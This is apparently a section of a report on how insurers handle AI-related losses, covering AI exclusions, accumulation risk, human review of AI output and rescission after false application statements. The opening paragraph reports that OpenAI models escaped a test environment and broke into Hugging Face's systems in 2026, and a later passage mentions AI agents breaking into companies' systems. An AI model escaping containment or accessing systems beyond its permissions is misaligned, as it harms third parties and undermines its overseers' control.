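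According to CSIS, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. For Hugging Face, this was ordinary unauthorised access, even though the intruder was a machine. A claim is harder when a company is harmed by its own agent. CSIS notes that such a claim may depend on how the policy defines a "user", because a definition that includes only employees and contractors would leave the agent out.

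An agent can also cause a loss by making an expensive decision while working as designed. Some insurers may treat such a loss as outside cyber insurance, according to Reuters. The company might then claim on its errors-and-omissions policy, if it has one and a client suffered the loss. Requiring a person to approve the agent's actions might prevent the bad decision, but a bad decision that was approved would still not be a security event.

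Insurers may still add exclusions. Executives told Reuters that parts of the industry were discussing narrow exclusions for events in which a single AI model causes losses at many organisations. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. CSIS does not describe their wording or say which policies they would modify.

### Do the insurers' reasons hold up?

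Insurers give three main reasons for excluding AI: they have few past claims to learn from, they cannot see how the systems work or how customers use them, and one fault could cause a great many losses.

The first claim is true, but the evidence usually offered for it is weak. Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, reports that American lawsuits involving generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, but the percentage alone does not show how many lawsuits there were. Carrier Management reports that patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of these lawsuits. Many such claims concern how developers built their systems, which matters little to a restaurant or an accounting firm.

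CSIS also argues that AI losses have no stable average, because they range from Air Canada's few hundred dollars to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. But those are different kinds of claim against very different companies. An insurer of accountants already knows roughly what wrong tax advice costs a client, and that cost is the same whether a person or a chatbot gave the advice. The insurer does not know how often the chatbot will be wrong, or how many clients will receive the same wrong answer.

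Excluding AI also delays better data, because an insurer that pays no AI claims learns little about their cost. The first cyber insurers faced a similar shortage of data in the late 1990s and, according to CSIS, sold narrow cover with very low limits. That let them collect claims data without risking much on any one customer.

The second reason, opacity, combines two problems. The first is that an insurer may not know how a model reaches its answers. Insurers cover accountants on their record without knowing how they think, but a model's record is a less reliable guide because its supplier can change the model overnight. The second is that an insurer doesn't know what its customers do with AI. CSIS lists how diligently a firm keeps humans in the loop among the things that the firm knows but its insurer cannot verify. Insurers can learn more by asking questions and inspecting records, but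 the Lloyd's Market Association acknowledges that underwriters collect little data on AI use, so insurers are partly responsible for the opacity.

Accumulation is the best of the three reasons. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a $400 million loss at one company but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

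An insurer needs far more capital if one AI flaw can make all its customers claim in the same year. Suppose it covers 1,000 accounting firms, and each has a 1% chance each year of a $400,000 claim over AI advice. Expected losses are $4 million a year. If the firms' mistakes are independent, about ten firms will claim in a typical year, and more than 20 will do so in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that gives every firm the same wrong answer. Expected losses are still $4 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $400 million in the other. Insuring more firms that use the same model would make that loss even larger.

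Real firms fall somewhere between these two cases. They use different models for different work, and some have people who will catch the error before it reaches a client. Human review could therefore reduce accumulation as well as individual losses, although accountants at many firms may miss the same error if it is plausible enough.

Cyber insurers also face the risk that one failure will cause losses at many companies at once, yet their market grew to nearly $15 billion in 2025, by Munich Re's estimate. CSIS thinks this risk is worse for AI, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. But CSIS also compares AI to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty software update disabled computers at many companies, and that weakens the contrast with cyber.

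Accumulation risk also justifies much narrower exclusions than many insurers have adopted. An insurer worried that one model's failure could cause many claims at once could exclude losses from a common failure, or cap its total payments for one. The broad ISO exclusion also removes cover for a single false sentence in an advertisement, which would not threaten an insurer's solvency.

Insurers also have difficulty recovering losses from AI companies, though they mention this less often. After paying a claim, an insurer can normally try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. But OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, CSIS reports, and other AI companies offer similar terms. If the accounting firm paid $6,000 a year for its model, its insurer might recover $6,000 of a $400,000 loss. AI companies promise to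 protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but those promises would not cover bad tax advice.

### What London underwriters expected

The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in mid-2025 because it had no market data on AI claims. Members chose from 65 scenarios in which AI caused a loss and answered 31 questions about the ones they chose. The survey received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, but only four scenarios received the minimum of six responses needed for analysis.

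The association rated each scenario for viability (how likely the loss was to occur) and magnitude (the size of the loss relative to typical policy limits), then multiplied the two ratings to get an overall impact. The response counts in the table are inferred from the percentages it published.

| Scenario | Responses | Viability (out of 5) | Magnitude (out of 5) | Overall impact (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
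| AI gives a client wrong advice | 19 | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 (moderate) |
| AI malfunction stops a business's systems | 8 | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 (moderate) |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 11 | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 (low) |
| AI-designed or AI-made product needs a recall | 6 | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 (minimal) |

Wrong professional advice worried underwriters most. About 11 people, or 58% of those who answered, thought a loss might reach the full policy limit. Yet 89% thought their customers' precautions were adequate. A third did not know whether customers tested their AI properly, so at least a fifth must have approved of the precautions without knowing about the testing. The association warns that the answers are mostly opinions, and that respondents found the questions hard because they knew little about how customers used AI.

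Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) concluded that underwriters had only a modest degree of concern about AI losses, which seems hard to reconcile with a rush to exclude AI. This is partly because most of the filings came from American insurers, not London ones. The survey also asked about the size of each loss, so it did not measure the risk of thousands of losses at once. It also preceded the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. David Powell, the association's head of technical underwriting, said in the same publication that underwriters expected exposures to grow as businesses relied on AI for more decisions.

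In its comments on professional advice, the association compared relying on AI to relying on junior staff and said the difference might be scale. It added that businesses could not get the full benefit of AI if people had to oversee its output constantly. Insurers that require human review of all output would therefore be asking customers to give up some of that benefit.

### The brokers' objection and the insurers' answer

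Brokers have been the most prominent critics of broad exclusions within the industry. On an October 2026 earnings call, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as reported by Saini (2026) in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Doyle said claims had been very limited so far and that he wanted a better understanding of how AI risks accumulate.

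Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argues that much AI risk is an existing risk in a new form. Studer thinks it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss, so an exclusion would lead to disputes and gaps in cover. Studer also thinks some AI risks expose flaws in existing insurance, which insurers could fix by adapting their products, but is not certain that any risk is entirely unique to AI.

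Marsh is a business insurance broker, so it has an interest in policies that cover more, but its argument about causes is good. When an employee edits an AI draft and a manager approves it, an insurer that excludes AI has to work out whose mistake caused the loss. An insurer that covers the whole job can pay without working this out.

Explaining the insurers' position to Carrier Management, Verisk's Lam said that if underwriters cannot exclude the part of a risk they are unable to price, they might "just walk away from the risk". A restaurant would rather have general liability insurance without AI cover than none at all.

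That is a fair reason to have exclusions available and to use them on a company whose AI could injure thousands of people. It is a weaker reason to attach one to every policy, because few insurers would stop covering restaurants over AI-written menus. According to Big “I”, insurers may instead reserve a filed exclusion for customers that look especially risky.

Competition may also limit how far exclusions spread. McMullin expects insurers to quickly adopt some form of AI exclusion in most lines, but thinks aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive. Some insurers may instead cover AI for an extra premium, and customers can push for that at renewal. Small firms that buy standard policies will have less power to negotiate this than large companies represented by a broker like Marsh.

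## Do insurers require human review before they cover AI-driven work?

Insurers increasingly ask how people check AI-driven work, and many underwriters prefer human review, but mainstream liability insurers rarely seem to require it for cover. An insurer can press for review at four levels of strictness. The table shows each level for the accounting firm from the earlier examples, whose AI system answers clients' tax questions.

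| Degree of force | What the insurer does | Cover for an answer nobody reviewed | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks on the application who checks the answers | Unaffected, if the firm replied accurately | Increasingly common |
| Preference | Offers better terms if an accountant checks them | Covered, perhaps up to a lower limit | Often reported, rarely measured |
| Carve-back | Excludes AI losses but restores cover for supervised work | Excluded | Reported in negotiations, without published wording |
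| Condition | Makes an accountant's review a duty under the policy | At risk | Mostly suggestions |

### Questions on the application

Eileen Garczynski of the broker EPIC told Snape that underwriters who insure American lawyers were asking about AI years before the claims described earlier arrived. Bolivar's *AI claims reach legal malpractice market* reports that the insurers in EPIC's latest survey together cover more than 80% of the Am Law 200, a ranking of the largest American law firms. Large firms have therefore probably been asked about AI, but small firms may not have been, since they may buy from other insurers.

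In England, Marc Rowson of the broker Lockton told the Law Gazette that insurers look for "the human element of verification" and want to know about the accuracy of a firm's work, its data security and its precautions. Rowson called it a myth that insurers are worried about firms using AI, and said most want firms to embrace it.

Insurers of architects and engineers have moved more slowly. The National Society of Professional Engineers surveys them every year with two other professional bodies, and its *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) reports that most underwriters had not yet made AI an underwriting criterion, though they were beginning to ask how firms supervise and review AI-assisted work. Underwriters who have no criterion for judging the answers are only gathering information, so a firm that answers badly may still get the same policy.

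The Lloyd's Market Association's *The impact of artificial intelligence on the international E&O market*, published in September 2025, gives London underwriters nine example questions for professional firms about AI. Only one concerns checking. It covers how the firm trains its staff and what procedures it has to assess AI outputs for accuracy. The others deal with matters such as confidential data, billing, and whether clients have agreed to the use of AI. The association describes the list as illustrative.

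In *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, the law firm Browne Jacobson suggests that insurers ask whether there is "always a human reviewer for important decisions or work product". This is advice to insurers, so it doesn't show what they ask in practice.

Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, write that underwriters are beginning to ask for evidence of human-in-the-loop arrangements. The practice was new, which fits the finding reported earlier that London underwriters collected little data on customers' AI use in mid-2025. Nobody appears to have counted how many application forms now ask about these arrangements.

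The wording of the question also matters. If an underwriter asks only whether the accounting firm "reviews AI output", the firm might say yes because an accountant reads every answer before it goes out, which is human review, or because somebody reads fifty of them each Friday, which is monitoring. A firm that says yes when it only monitors may have trouble when it makes a claim.

### Why underwriters prefer a person in the loop

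The fullest evidence of what underwriters think comes from an interview study by Lior (2025), *E/Insuring the AI Age*. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, spoke to insurers, reinsurers, brokers, AI companies and businesses looking for cover, mostly in the United States and Britain. The broker WTW's research department supported the work. The interviews about human review took place in June and July 2024, before most AI exclusions existed. They are a good guide to the range of opinion in the industry, but not to how many insurers hold each opinion.

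Opinion was split. Lior reports that some cyber underwriters were concerned about having no human in the loop, but cites just one interview for this, with the chief underwriting officer of a large insurer. The concern was that attacks would escalate once AI could carry them out without people, not that a customer's unsupervised chatbot would give bad advice. This is therefore weak evidence that insurers want their customers to review AI output.

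George Lewin-Smith and Mark Titmarsh, the founders of the AI insurance company Testudo, were much more relaxed about removing human review. They told Lior that insurance can "take humans out of the loop as a solution" to concerns about AI liability, because the policy would cover the cost of a failure. The insurance would be only for developers who kept to safety standards, which would limit moral hazard, and they stressed that it complements good controls. Testudo has a commercial interest in this position, since a company that removes its reviewers has more reason to buy AI insurance.

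Two other interviewees thought there is always a person to hold responsible. Lauren Finnis of WTW said that even if nobody is physically in the loop, somebody in the background should be liable for the harm. A cyber underwriter said that blaming the computer is a policyholder's "first mistake". Somebody can be liable even without a reviewer, since the accounting firm's client could sue the firm whether or not an accountant had read the answer.

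A reviewer may still take the blame. Lior uses the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the legal and moral responsibility when a system fails, borrowing it from a 2023 article by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. Lior and Madhok add that this person may have little or no ability to prevent the harm.

Suppose the accounting firm gives one accountant 200 AI-drafted answers to approve in a four-hour afternoon. That leaves 72 seconds for each, too little time to look up a difficult tax rule. If the accountant approves a wrong answer, the client still loses $400,000, and the firm's insurer still pays the claim, because professional indemnity covers mistakes by the firm's staff. The review hasn't reduced the loss, but the accountant may now be blamed for it and face professional discipline.

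Even this kind of review may benefit the insurer, because it turns an AI failure into a familiar claim over human error. Underwriters could therefore prefer human review even where it prevents few losses. To reduce losses, an insurer would have to ask how long reviewers spend on each answer, what they compare it with, and how often they reject answers.

The preference can affect what an insurer offers. In their December 2025 article, Lior and Madhok write that some insurers will cover fully autonomous AI, but often with lower limits or strict conditions. Insurers may see such a system as a product that must be extremely well designed. If the accounting firm's policy had a limit of $1 million for reviewed answers and $250,000 for unreviewed ones, the firm would have to pay at least $150,000 of its client's $400,000 loss if nobody had checked the answer.

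Lior and Madhok call the preference a bias and think it may weaken if AI systems prove very reliable. For now, they advise companies to document their human oversight because it will help them with underwriters. They don't name any insurer that sets lower limits or say how much lower those limits are, so their article is better evidence of a tendency than of a rule. Madhok works for WTW, a broker that sees many insurers' offers but also has a commercial interest in selling advice.

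### Carve-backs for supervised work

None of the exclusions quoted in full earlier makes an exception for supervised work, but some policyholders may have negotiated one. WBOC's *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, a press release for architecture and engineering firms, calls a carve-back for supervised use the "most common negotiated outcome". This would restore the firm's cover for AI tools used under human oversight, but the exclusion would still apply to unsupervised or autonomous AI.

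This is the most direct claim that insurers offer cover in return for human review, but little evidence supports it. Even the most common result of negotiation may be rare if few firms negotiate. The release says that firms with documented checks and professional sign-off "often" get broader wording, but insurers do not appear to have published any such carve-back. Other lawyers' accounts make it plausible that some exist. Haynes Boone, which advises policyholders, stresses that AI exclusions are negotiable. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that some insurers are introducing endorsements that restore AI cover under well-defined conditions, but do not say that human review is one of them.

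A firm that is offered a carve-back should read it closely. Fenwick lists restrictive carve-backs among the ways in which insurers are quietly reducing cover. Imagine three versions for the accounting firm:

- Cover for AI that the firm uses "under human oversight" might include a chatbot whose conversations somebody samples every Friday.
- Cover for answers that an accountant has "approved" would include an answer that the accountant approved in three seconds.
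- Cover for answers that an accountant has "checked against the tax code" would require real work, and a record of it.

The firm would probably have to produce the record of human review, because in many American states the policyholder, not the insurer, has to prove that an exception to an exclusion applies. An exception for supervised work can therefore leave a firm without cover if an accountant checked the answer carefully but kept no evidence of the check.

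An exclusion's definition of AI could also leave supervised work covered. DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a presentation to the London market, includes a definition from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, which describes AI as "a technology that is autonomous". If an insurer excluded losses from AI and used this definition, the accounting firm could argue that its drafting tool is not autonomous because an accountant must approve every answer. The insurer could reply that the tool writes each answer by itself, before the accountant approves it. DAC Beachcroft lists the definition alongside several others, which does not mean that an insurer has adopted it.

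Coverage under some policies may depend on whether a person or an AI makes the decision. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) tells companies to look for new endorsements that contain phrases such as "autonomous decision-making". A Chubb checklist prompts buyers to check whether exclusions for automated decision-making apply to them. A lender whose staff make the final decision on every loan would have a good argument that such an exclusion does not apply, but the argument would be weaker if they had accepted all of the AI's last 10,000 recommendations.

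### Binding conditions

Making human review a condition of cover is the strongest way for an insurer to require it, but there is less evidence for this than for any other method. Lior and Madhok present it as a possibility, writing that underwriters "might stipulate" regular bias audits, or human review of AI outputs in high-stakes cases, and that a company that did not comply could lose its cover. Mainstream liability policies containing such a condition are hard to find, although it is easy to find articles that state the possibility as a general fact about insurers.

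Large companies negotiate their policy wording privately, and some of those policies may require human review. Specialist AI insurers also set their own requirements, which a later section covers. But if mainstream insurers had adopted a standard condition on human review, brokers and policyholders' lawyers would probably have published and criticised it, as they did with Berkley's exclusion and the Verisk forms.

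An exclusion for unreviewed work would have much the same effect as a condition requiring review. In a table of 12 kinds of insurance, Lior and Madhok list "lack of oversight" as a potential exclusion in technology errors-and-omissions policies, and unsupervised or unapproved AI use as one in professional indemnity. For media liability insurance, which covers publishers and broadcasters, they list "unreviewed AI content" and note that the cover needs editorial review. Under such an exclusion, a magazine that published an AI-written article with invented quotations could lack cover if no editor had read it. These exclusions are also possibilities, and the table does not show how many policies contain them.

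Not all insurers require human review when they use AI themselves. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Survey on AI Risk Management* (2026) asked firms in the Lloyd's market how they govern their own use of AI. Of the 39 firms that completed it, just over 60% said that human oversight and review of AI outputs or decisions was mandatory. These answers concern the firms' own systems, which they know far better than their customers'.

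A strict condition also faces a commercial objection. Phil Dawson of Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, said that companies use advanced AI to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions", TPI Media Group reports. Such a company might buy a policy that requires review of every decision and then not comply, or choose an insurer that does not impose this condition.

### When a professional misses the machine's mistake

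Human review matters most in errors-and-omissions insurance, because its customers sell their judgement. According to the Lloyd's Market Association, professional liability policies do not distinguish between claims that involve generative AI and claims that do not. If an accountant gives negligent advice, the policy covers it whether the accountant relied on a chatbot, an old textbook or a trainee. An insurer that wants to treat AI differently has to change the policy wording.

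In an example from the association's report, an underwriter "may be prepared to cover human failure in not detecting the error", but not a problem with the firm's own systems or software, which would generally fall under a cyber policy.

Under that approach, the accounting firm would be covered if an accountant read a draft containing the wrong tax rule, missed the error and sent the draft to the client. If the system sent the same answer directly to the client, the insurer could call the loss a software problem and refuse to pay. The firm's cyber insurer might also refuse, because nobody had attacked the system and it had not stopped working. The errors-and-omissions policy would in effect require human review, even if the word "review" appeared nowhere in it.

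The firm would reply that its managers decided to let the system answer clients without an accountant, and that if this was careless, it was a human failure too. The insurer would answer that it had agreed to cover people who failed to notice errors, but not people who chose not to look for them. A well-drafted clause would settle the point. Another weakness, for an insurer that wants fewer claims, is that the firm would be covered for even the most careless review. An accountant who approved the answer in three seconds would also have failed to detect the error.

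The association offered the distinction only as one way an underwriter might word an exclusion. Commentators have made it sound firmer. Francis-Pike and colleagues, for example, write in their account of the report that an underwriter "will not provide cover" for problems with the firm's systems.

Some British policies may already have a similar effect by accident. Law360's *AI chatbot liability gaps in UK professional indemnity and cyber insurance* (2025) reports that experts warn professional indemnity policies typically will not pay when an AI system gives wrong information directly to a customer. Lawyers attributed this to standard exclusions insurers had introduced to limit cyber losses. The Lloyd's Market Association, however, thinks a broad cyber exclusion may be ineffective where the software is only incidental to the professional service. That would help an accountant who used AI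 to draft a letter, but probably not a firm whose chatbot was the service.

Human review could also affect whether a repeated error counts as one claim or several. Suppose the system gives ten clients the same wrong rule, and each loses $400,000. The insurer pays at most $1 million if the policy treats these losses as one claim with a $1 million limit, but $3.75 million if it treats them as ten claims, each with its own $1 million limit and $25,000 deductible. The association expects it to be difficult to decide how many claims there are when an AI tool repeats an error. The firm might have a better argument for ten claims if ten accountants had each reviewed an answer and missed the error than if the software had sent all ten answers without review.

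### Lawyers and the case of Garfield.Law

Courts have been clearer than insurers that lawyers must review AI-generated work. The Lloyd's Market Association describes an English case in which a barrister who relied on AI misquoted legislation and cited five cases that did not exist. The barrister's side won, but the court reduced its costs award by £7,000 and referred the matter to the regulators. The judge said that using cases invented by AI without verifying them is negligent.

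A duty imposed by a court affects insurance differently from a condition in a policy. A lawyer who breaks the court's rule is negligent, and errors-and-omissions insurance is meant to cover negligence. If the policy itself required the check, the insurer might be able to refuse to pay because the lawyer skipped it.

Solicitors in England have some protection against AI exclusions, because their compulsory insurance must meet minimum terms. The Legal Services Board's *Clarificatory changes to the MTCs* explains that this insurance is meant to cover losses from events that also make the firm liable under civil law, and that a clause in the terms restricts cyber exclusions for that reason. By the same reasoning, an insurer probably could not exclude a client's negligence claim from the compulsory cover merely because AI had drafted the advice. This is an inference from a clause about cyber losses,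 not an established rule about AI, and it may not apply to any extra insurance a firm buys above the compulsory amount.

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law as the first law firm built around AI. Its system helps small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts. It takes them through the steps needed to bring a case to trial and can draft the particulars of claim, the document that sets out the case for the court. It cannot advise them on whether they have a good case.

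The Lloyd's Market Association reports three safeguards at Garfield.Law. The firm says it has strong internal processes to check outputs before it releases them. It also advises users to check the facts before sending anything to the debtor or the court. The regulator approved the firm on the basis that named solicitors would be accountable if the system's outputs went wrong. The firm also had to have a minimum level of insurance.

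These facts show that Garfield.Law has checks and must have insurance, but not that its insurer required the checks. "Internal processes" could mean that a solicitor reads every document, or that solicitors read samples and software checks the rest. The named solicitors could become liability sponges if the system produces more documents than they can supervise. If they can change or stop the system, their accountability gives them a good reason to do so. Users can usefully check dates and amounts, but a builder owed £3,000 can hardly be expected to notice a legal error in the particulars of claim.

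### Accountants, architects and doctors

The Lloyd's Market Association cites a survey by Chartered Accountants Worldwide in which 70% of accountants used generative AI for work at least monthly. Among those aged 18 to 24, 83% used it at least weekly. The youngest accountants are likely to have the least experience of spotting errors, so a rule that "an accountant" must review each answer would leave open how experienced the reviewer must be.

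Browne Jacobson suggests that insurers ask accounting firms how they verify AI-generated tax returns, financial statements and audit reports. It also points underwriters to June 2025 guidance on AI in audits from Britain's Financial Reporting Council. Insurers could rely on such professional standards instead of writing their own rules, but there is little public evidence of what insurers require from accountants in practice.

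For architects and engineers, the NSPE survey is better evidence because insurers themselves answered it. Their main message was that licensed professionals remain responsible for verifying work produced with AI, just as they are for work by an intern or a drafter. Insurers had reason to care about supervision before AI arrived, as they reported that younger staff were moving into demanding roles more quickly and that errors from insufficient oversight had become a common cause of losses that reach the policy limit.

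Insurers' concern about AI has grown faster than their requirements. In a survey by the broker Ames & Gough, 80% of insurers of design firms called AI adoption a potential disruptor of their market, according to CCE Online News. That answer covers concerns ranging from more claims to disputes over who is accountable, and it does not show how many insurers require human review.

Design work also shows why "human review" needs a definition. The Lloyd's Market Association notes that architects use generative tools to evaluate thousands of versions of a design. Nobody could examine all of them, but an architect can thoroughly check the chosen version, including its structure, fire exits and compliance with building codes. That check would protect the building's users from a dangerous design, but it would not reveal that the software had wrongly rejected a cheaper one.

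The evidence is thinnest for doctors. Lior and Madhok's example of a professional indemnity claim is a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because of an AI tool, and they list "unsupervised/unapproved" AI use as a potential exclusion for this insurance. The word "unapproved" could exclude a claim against a doctor who carefully checked the suggestion of a chatbot that the hospital had not authorised, while "unsupervised" could exclude a claim against a hospital that let an authorised system send patients home without a doctor. Insurers of doctors do not appear to have published a general rule for either case.

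### Cyber insurance and checks on payments

Cyber insurers have mostly just asked questions about AI. WTW's head of cyber and errors-and-omissions insurance for North America told Lior in September 2024 that underwriters would ask more about AI for both kinds of policy, but "that is all it will be" for the time being. The executive's reason was that these policies already cover hardware and software failures, and AI is software. The cyber insurers who spoke to Reuters in 2026, described earlier, had also mostly kept their existing policy wording.

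These insurers have long cared about a human check against fraud, in which an employee phones a supplier on a number the company already holds before paying a new bank account or changing the supplier's details. Some insurers ask whether a company does this, and some cover fraudulent payments only if it does. AI makes the check more valuable. Lior describes how criminals can use faked video calls to deceive employees, and notes that crime policies usually limit cover for this kind of deception to $1 million.

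A call-back verifies the person requesting the money but doesn't check an AI system's work. If a company's own AI agent misreads an invoice and pays a real supplier ten times too much, the supplier would truthfully confirm its bank details and the call would not prevent the loss. An employee who compared the payment with the original order would be more likely to catch the error. A company that lets an agent handle payments from start to finish may also remove the employee who used to make the call, and its fraud cover may depend on that check.

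## What happens to the cover if the promised review did not take place?

A firm that promised to review every AI output but did not may lose part of a claim, the whole claim or its policy. The result depends on where it made the promise, when the promise stopped being true, and which law governs the policy.

Suppose the accounting firm from the earlier examples applies for errors-and-omissions insurance and writes on the form, "A qualified accountant reviews every AI answer before it reaches a client." Its accountants review only one in ten. An unreviewed answer then costs a client $400,000. The policy has no AI exclusion, so the insurer would ordinarily pay $375,000 after the deductible, but when it investigates, it discovers that the firm doesn't review most answers.

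| What went wrong | Likely result in the United States | Likely result in England |
|---|---|---|
| The firm was already reviewing one in ten when it applied | The insurer may cancel the policy from its start; the test varies by state | The insurer refuses all claims, applies different terms or pays a share |
| The policy made review of every answer a condition | The insurer may refuse the claim; some states ask whether the breach raised the risk | The insurer may refuse this claim |
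| The firm cut back during the year, and the policy required neither review nor notice | Usually covered, with a possible exception in California | Covered, but the firm must disclose the change at renewal |

### A false statement in the application

American insurers can respond to a false application by rescinding the policy, which cancels it from its start. The firm would lose cover for the September claim and for every other claim under the policy, including those unrelated to AI.

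State laws differ on when an insurer may void a policy over a misstatement in the application. Ingram (2005), in *Misrepresentations in Applications For Insurance*, sorts them into four groups. In many states, any material misstatement is enough, even an innocent one. Some states require either an intent to deceive or a material misstatement, and others require either an intent to deceive or an increased risk of loss. The states hardest on insurers require both intent and materiality. A partner who honestly believed that colleagues were reading every AI answer could therefore lose the policy in one state and keep it in another.

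A statement is generally material if the truth could have changed the insurer's decision to offer cover, its terms or its price. New York's statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Representations by the insured*, is stricter. It treats a statement as material only if the truth would have led the insurer to refuse "such contract", and a court may consider how the insurer treated similar applicants. In an Illinois car insurance case that the law firm Traub Lieberman describes, the truth would have raised the premium by 35%, but the court held that this alone did not prove a greater risk.

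These tests could protect the accounting firm. As the previous section explained, many insurers ask about human review but have no rule on it. An insurer that had knowingly covered other firms that only sampled their AI output would struggle to prove it would have refused this one. But the firm could not rely on showing that an accountant would have missed the error anyway. According to the law firm Porter Wright (2020), a misstatement can be material in most states even if it did not contribute to the loss.

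The wording of the application's questions and answers also matters. *When the Application is the Risk (of Rescission)*, by Miller Nash, a law firm that advises policyholders, describes a clinic that lost its policy because it answered "no" to a question about past investigations without adding "to the best of its knowledge". In another case, an insurer failed to rescind a policy because five witnesses understood its question about fire code violations in five different ways. People could easily interpret "Do you review AI output?" in as many ways.

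### The Travelers case

The closest precedent concerns computer logins. In July 2022, Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind a $1 million cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer. ICS had stated that it required multi-factor authentication, meaning proof of identity in addition to a password, for administrative access. After a ransomware attack in May, Travelers alleged that ICS used it only on its firewall, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Reed Smith (2022) notes that the servers the attackers reached did not have it.

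No judge decided who was right, because the parties agreed in August that the policy was "null and void, from its inception" and that each would pay its own costs (Insurance Journal, 2022). The court entered an order to that effect on 30 August, according to Bortnick and Meer in *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*.

ICS may have given up a reasonable defence. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* points out that one of the questions did not mention servers, although a second form did. ICS had also certified its answers only to the best of its representative's knowledge and belief. Taft argues that, under Illinois law, Travelers would therefore have had to prove that the representative knew the answers were false.

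The comparison with human review is weak. Investigators can establish whether a server required a second login step, but it is harder to establish whether an accountant reviewed something, because a review can be anything from a glance to an hour's work. Most cyber insurers already demanded multi-factor authentication, so Travelers could plausibly say it would have refused to insure ICS without it, but few professional liability insurers could say the same about human review. The statement about logins was also allegedly false when ICS signed it, while a firm may honestly promise review and do less of it later.

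### How England treats the same statement

The UK's *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before it buys a policy. The business must disclose material facts that its senior managers know or that a reasonable search would reveal. Partners who never asked how many answers their staff reviewed could not plead ignorance. American applicants, by contrast, usually have to answer only the insurer's questions, according to Ingram.

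If the firm knew its statement was false or did not care, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium. The insurer has to prove this. If the firm was merely careless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth:

- If it would have declined the firm, it can refuse all claims but must return the premium.
- If it would have excluded unreviewed answers, it can treat the policy as containing that exclusion and pay nothing for the September claim.
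- If it would only have charged more, it can reduce the payment in proportion.

The formula for the last case is:

share of claim paid = premium charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged

Suppose the firm paid a premium of $20,000, and the insurer would have charged 35% more, as in the Illinois case, or $27,000, if it had known the truth. The insurer pays 20/27 of $375,000, or about $278,000. Under the Illinois court's reasoning, the same evidence would not have justified rescission, so the insurer would have owed the full $375,000.

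### A breached condition in the policy

Suppose the statement was true when the firm applied, but the policy also made review of every answer a condition of cover, and in June the firm cut back to reviewing one answer in ten.

An English insurer cannot create such a condition by declaring the application form the basis of the contract, because the Insurance Act prevents insurers from turning statements made before the contract into warranties, which are strict promises in a policy. The Act does allow a separate promise about future conduct. In *Lonham v Scotbeef* (2025), a warehouse company had promised its insurer that it would trade only on approved terms. It failed to make those terms part of its contract with a meat supplier, and the Court of Appeal held that the insurer did not have to pay for the supplier's spoiled meat. In *Court of Appeal landmark decision on the application of the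 Insurance Act*, Buckingham and Proctor, who represented the insurer, stress the difference between a statement about the present and a promise about the future.

If the review condition is a warranty, the breach suspends cover until the firm puts it right. Resuming full review in November would restore cover for later answers but not for those given in September, even if the client's loss emerged in December.

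Under section 11 of the Act, the insurer cannot rely on a breach if the firm shows that the breach could not have made the loss more likely in the circumstances in which it occurred. The *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) give the example of a flooded building whose window had the wrong lock. The insurer must pay, because the right lock would not have kept the water out.

This should preserve the firm's cover for a claim over advice that an accountant wrote without AI. It is unlikely to help with the September claim, because a review might have caught the error. Evidence that most accountants would have missed the error would not be enough, since the firm has to show that skipping the review *could not* have mattered.

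The position is less clear if the wrong answer was among the one in ten that an accountant did review. The firm would argue that skipping the other nine had no effect on this one. The insurer could cite the High Court's *MOK v Argo* (2024), which concerned a contaminated petrochemical cargo. The policy required somebody to inspect the loading pipes and certify them. The judge accepted that an inspection had taken place, but nobody produced a certificate until years after the loss. The cargo owner said only the paperwork was missing, but the judge replied that section 11 concerns compliance with the whole term, and that inspection and certification together could have reduced the risk of contamination.

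The judge's comments on section 11 were not needed to decide the case, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes, so later courts need not follow them. If they do, and the condition required the accountant both to check an answer and to record the check, an accountant who checked thoroughly but forgot to record it could leave the firm without cover. Approving the answer after the claim arrived would probably be too late.

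American states again differ. The New York State Senate's *Warranty defined; effect of breach* lets a breach defeat a claim only if it "materially increases the risk of loss". Leaving nine answers in ten unreviewed would probably meet that test. The *California Insurance Code* favours insurers more, because it lets either side rescind the policy when the other violates a material warranty, unless a more specific rule applies.

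### A change that the firm did not report

If the firm's statement was true when it applied and the policy contained no review condition, cutting back on review in June probably would not defeat the September claim. In England, the duty of fair presentation applies before the parties make a contract and when they vary it, but the Act does not impose a continuing duty to report changes. New York law likewise defines a representation as a statement of past or present fact, made at or before the time of the contract.

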